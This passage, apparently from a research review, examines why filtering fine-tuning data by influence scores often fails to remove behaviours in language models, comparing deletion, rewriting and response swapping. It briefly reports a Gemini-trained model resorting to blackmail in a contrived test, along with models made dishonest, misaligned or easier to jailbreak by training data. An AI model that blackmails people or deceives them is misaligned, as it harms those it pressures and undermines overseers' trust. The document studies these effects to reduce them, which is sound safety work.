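They offer two explanations for the other behaviours. The model may learn them during fine-tuning, from weak signals spread over nearly all the data. Or it may have learned them earlier, as parts of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, because its mid-training data already included Tulu 3, an older fine-tuning dataset that the new one partly reuses.

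Some of their other tests support this. Only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable as assistant responses, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning. When they counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay,", every behaviour moved closer to its level after fine-tuning. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that were weaker after training on code.

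They also repeated the experiment for two behaviours, starting from a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through mid-training and fine-tuning it for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings at 10%. This fits the idea that mid-training had already taught part of the behaviour. But another test indicated that the model had learned to validate feelings mainly during fine-tuning, so earlier learning doesn't fully explain why the filter failed.

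One reader replied to the post, arguing that whatever brings out an assistant character is spread across the text in ways that people can't interpret. The reader cited an earlier experiment in which a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, survived the removal of every example that seemed to carry it. A co-author of the post answered that an expert on Catholicism could probably find a slight slant in each of the remaining examples. If so, better judges might eventually be able to filter out such data.

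A program can find every instance of bold text, so its effect can be tested without attribution scores. Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training examples and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Another reader reported a quick replication, done with Claude, that partly conflicts with this result: removing the marks from the right data did reduce bold text. The reader understood the original test to have covered only the coding data, whereas the post describes removing the marks throughout.

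The same reader found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The fine-tuned model used bold text in 96% of its answers, so fine-tuning would have added 27 percentage points instead of 67, leaving a much smaller increase for any filter to remove. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and that the questions may have differed. The bold-text result is therefore uncertain until someone repeats it with the original questions and code.

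### Rewriting responses instead of removing them

A filter can fail because it selects the wrong examples or because removing examples is a weak way to change a model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by selecting examples once and then changing them in several ways. They studied abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They measured the average log-probability of short abstaining replies to 300 such questions.

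One study fine-tuned four models of one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tulu 3. For each model, the study used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. Each model's retraining runs all began from the same base model and used the same data order.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than those of making the same change to random examples. Some effects were the opposite of what was expected. For example, giving more weight to examples that should discourage abstention sometimes increased it. Trying other weights, or selecting half or twice as many examples, revealed no consistent pattern.

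Luo and colleagues then kept the selected instructions but replaced their responses with stock abstentions. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
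| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

In every model, rewriting the selected examples raised abstention more than rewriting random ones. Replacing the selected responses with stock offers to help lowered abstention, again by more than with random examples. The changes were largest for the two kinds of question that the influence scores had targeted, so the models had not simply learned to abstain on every question.

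Some of the added abstentions were mistakes. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% after the "discouraging" examples were rewritten. The willing replies expressed readiness to comply but did not answer the question, so they could teach a model to stop abstaining without teaching it to answer.

A smaller experiment on safety refusals in OLMo2-7B gave a similar pattern. Rewriting training examples could strengthen or weaken refusals, while deleting them or giving them extra weight had little systematic effect. Strengthening refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

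### Why rewriting does not test the influence prediction

An influence score concerns a change in an example's weight, but rewriting replaces the example $z$ with a different one, $z'$, which has a different gradient. If $I(z)$ is the predicted effect of a small increase in the weight of $z$ on the measured quantity, then to first order the rewrite changes that quantity by

$$\frac1n\big[I(z')-I(z)\big].$$

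The ranking uses only $I(z)$, the score of the original example. Deletion tests the prediction directly because its effect also depends only on $I(z)$. Rewriting $z$ as $z'$ is a less direct test, since it could succeed because $I(z')$ is large, even if every original score were wrong.

Suppose every rewritten example has a score of 5. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, the predicted effect of rewriting an example is then 8 if its original score was $-3$, 5 if it was 0, and 2 if it was 3. This would explain why rewriting the "discouraging" examples raised abstention more than rewriting the "encouraging" ones in three of the four models. But it would also mean that rewriting random examples, whose scores are mostly near zero, should raise abstention more than rewriting the "encouraging" ones, and the opposite happened in all four models. If the first-order reasoning holds, abstaining responses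 must have had more effect when paired with the selected instructions than with random ones.

The ranking therefore seems to find instructions that are relevant to abstention. Luo and colleagues found that examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions. In OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the absolute value of their scores also selected good targets for rewriting, but the sign is needed to predict whether deleting an example would raise or lower abstention. Rankings from OLMo2-1B also worked for rewriting in the other three models, as expected if the rankings mostly reflect the content of the instructions.

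### Dropping prompts and swapping responses

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned its base version on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, using either the dataset's own responses or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model trained on the Gemini responses often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits did not persist when the model was trained on the dataset's own responses.

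For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Training on Gemini responses for these prompts and OLMo responses for the rest produced the doubts about the date, and swapping the two sources removed them. But dropping the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini responses for the rest had almost no effect. A set of 540 prompts involving roleplay gave the same pattern for blackmail.

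The Gemini responses to date prompts were therefore sufficient to cause the trait but not necessary, because other Gemini responses could also cause it. Replacing them with OLMo responses removed one cause and added another, by training the model on responses to date prompts that lacked the trait. Rewriting a response to encourage abstention also adds a new cause.

Google DeepMind argues that attribution based on small removals suits behaviours that depend on a few particular examples, but not behaviours that any sufficiently large part of the data would produce. Duplicate examples cause a similar problem, but here the examples need not share any text. For behaviours of the second kind, even exact leave-one-out scores would be close to zero, although ranking the examples by score would still produce a top 10%.

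### Filters that changed behaviour

Filtering has worked better for behaviours with a specific source. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, includes a test with errors planted in the training data, such as answers that give Canada instead of Italy. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name and retraining made the model give the false answers less often. On average over five runs, attribution methods did better than simpler baselines.

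Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. After preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two responses to each prompt, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, when the request included a formatting instruction. The researchers used a probe to rank the 378,000 training pairs, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model, which reduced harmful responses by 63%. The probe did better than a gradient method and a language-model judge at this removal size, but worse than both at the smallest.

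In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels reduced harmful responses by 78%, again more than removal did. Filtering probably worked here because the behaviour was new at this stage of training and many pairs directly rewarded it.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. An automated attack succeeded against Qwen3 1.7B trained on the remaining data in 37% of cases, compared with 48% after training on all the data, 52% after random removal and 47% after removal by a language-model judge. These figures are averages over three seeds. Three other models also became harder to attack.

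The filter used by Reddy and colleagues removed about 40% of the examples from two datasets meant to teach safety, and the models still became safer, so it was not simply a content filter. It also differed from an influence function because it left out the curvature term and used gradients computed in a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters. The result shows that gradients can guide a useful filter, but not that they predict the effect of removing any one example.

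Influence functions can also distinguish between examples that are all harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model fine-tuned on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered that rate, and removing the least influential 20% raised it. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same barely changed these results, so the effect did not come from shorter training. The data was also highly redundant, since fine-tuning on a random 5% of it could produce slightly more misalignment than using all of it.

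A better measured quantity can also help. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, filtered data that made models dishonest. For each target question they compared a dishonest reply with an honest one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model would choose the dishonest reply if it had only these two options, after adjusting for length. Their measured quantity is the average of

$$-\log(1-\pi),$$

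which is the loss for choosing the honest reply. Its gradient gives each pair a weight of $\pi$, so a pair with $\pi=0.9$ counts nine times as much as one with $\pi=0.1$, if their other gradients are the same size.

Lin, Chen and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model, type of bad data and share of bad data. The average dishonesty rate was 57.2% without filtering, 56.9% after random removal, 57.2% after filtering with LESS and 53.1% after filtering with PRISM. Each combination had only one run, but PRISM beat random removal in 19 of them and tied in the other. In eight combinations, they also tested versions of PRISM without the weights or without the paired replies, and the full method did best in seven. This supports the view that some failures come from a poor choice of what to measure, although the improvement was small.

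Other filters have had partial success or none. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) often reduced misalignment by filtering on content, and also trained a model on a random half of the data to check for the effects of using less data. *DataShield* (2026) removed the riskiest 20% of examples from ordinary instruction data. Attacks then succeeded less often, but in one case a filtered Llama 3 model still complied with 60% of harmful requests, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), removing examples chosen by standard influence functions and retraining a small language model from scratch did not effectively reduce toxicity, even though the influence scores combined many toxic queries.

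### Separating the causes of failure

A filter can fail because the scores are inaccurate, because log-probability does not capture the behaviour, because the remaining data is redundant with what the filter removed, or because the model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning. Each control in these experiments rules out only some of these explanations.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
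|---|---|---|
| Random removal of the same size | An effect of having less data | Why targeted removal did no better |
| Harmful data with a known source | A method that can't find such data at all | Errors on less obvious data |
| Judges and probes alongside influence scores | Log-probability as the only problem | Errors that all the methods share |
| Training only on unrelated data | The need for a small set of relevant examples | Whether the data teaches the behaviour or brings it out |
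| Testing the model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning as the only source of a behaviour | How much fine-tuning added |
| Rewriting random examples in the same way | The new responses as the whole cause | Whether the original scores were accurate |

For most of the behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied, bad scores and a bad measured quantity are unlikely to be the main problem. The judge and the probe also failed, although neither uses the log-probability of a response, and training on code alone, which involved no scores, still produced the behaviours. Redundancy and earlier learning are harder to separate, because both predict that unrelated data would be enough to produce the behaviour. A cleaner test would start from a model that had never seen assistant-style text and fine-tune it on data with every sign of the behaviour removed. If the behaviour still appeared, earlier learning could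 not be the reason.

The cause of the failed deletions in the abstention experiments is less clear. Abstention changed readily when the responses changed, so the models' earlier training had not made it unchangeable. EK-FAC may have given examples the wrong sign, the log-probability of short stock replies may not track abstention, or the models may have learned much the same thing from the other 62,400 examples. Luo and colleagues judged the retrained models by whether they abstained, not by the log-probability that the scores predict.

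Measuring both log-probability and abstention in the same retrained models would help to distinguish these causes. If deletion changed the log-probability as predicted but not abstention, the log-probability would be the wrong quantity to measure. If the log-probability did not change as predicted, the estimates would be wrong, at least for removing 1,600 examples together. If both the predicted and the actual changes were tiny, redundancy would be the most likely explanation. Deleting every example about unanswerable questions would then be a more informative test than deleting the top 2.5%.
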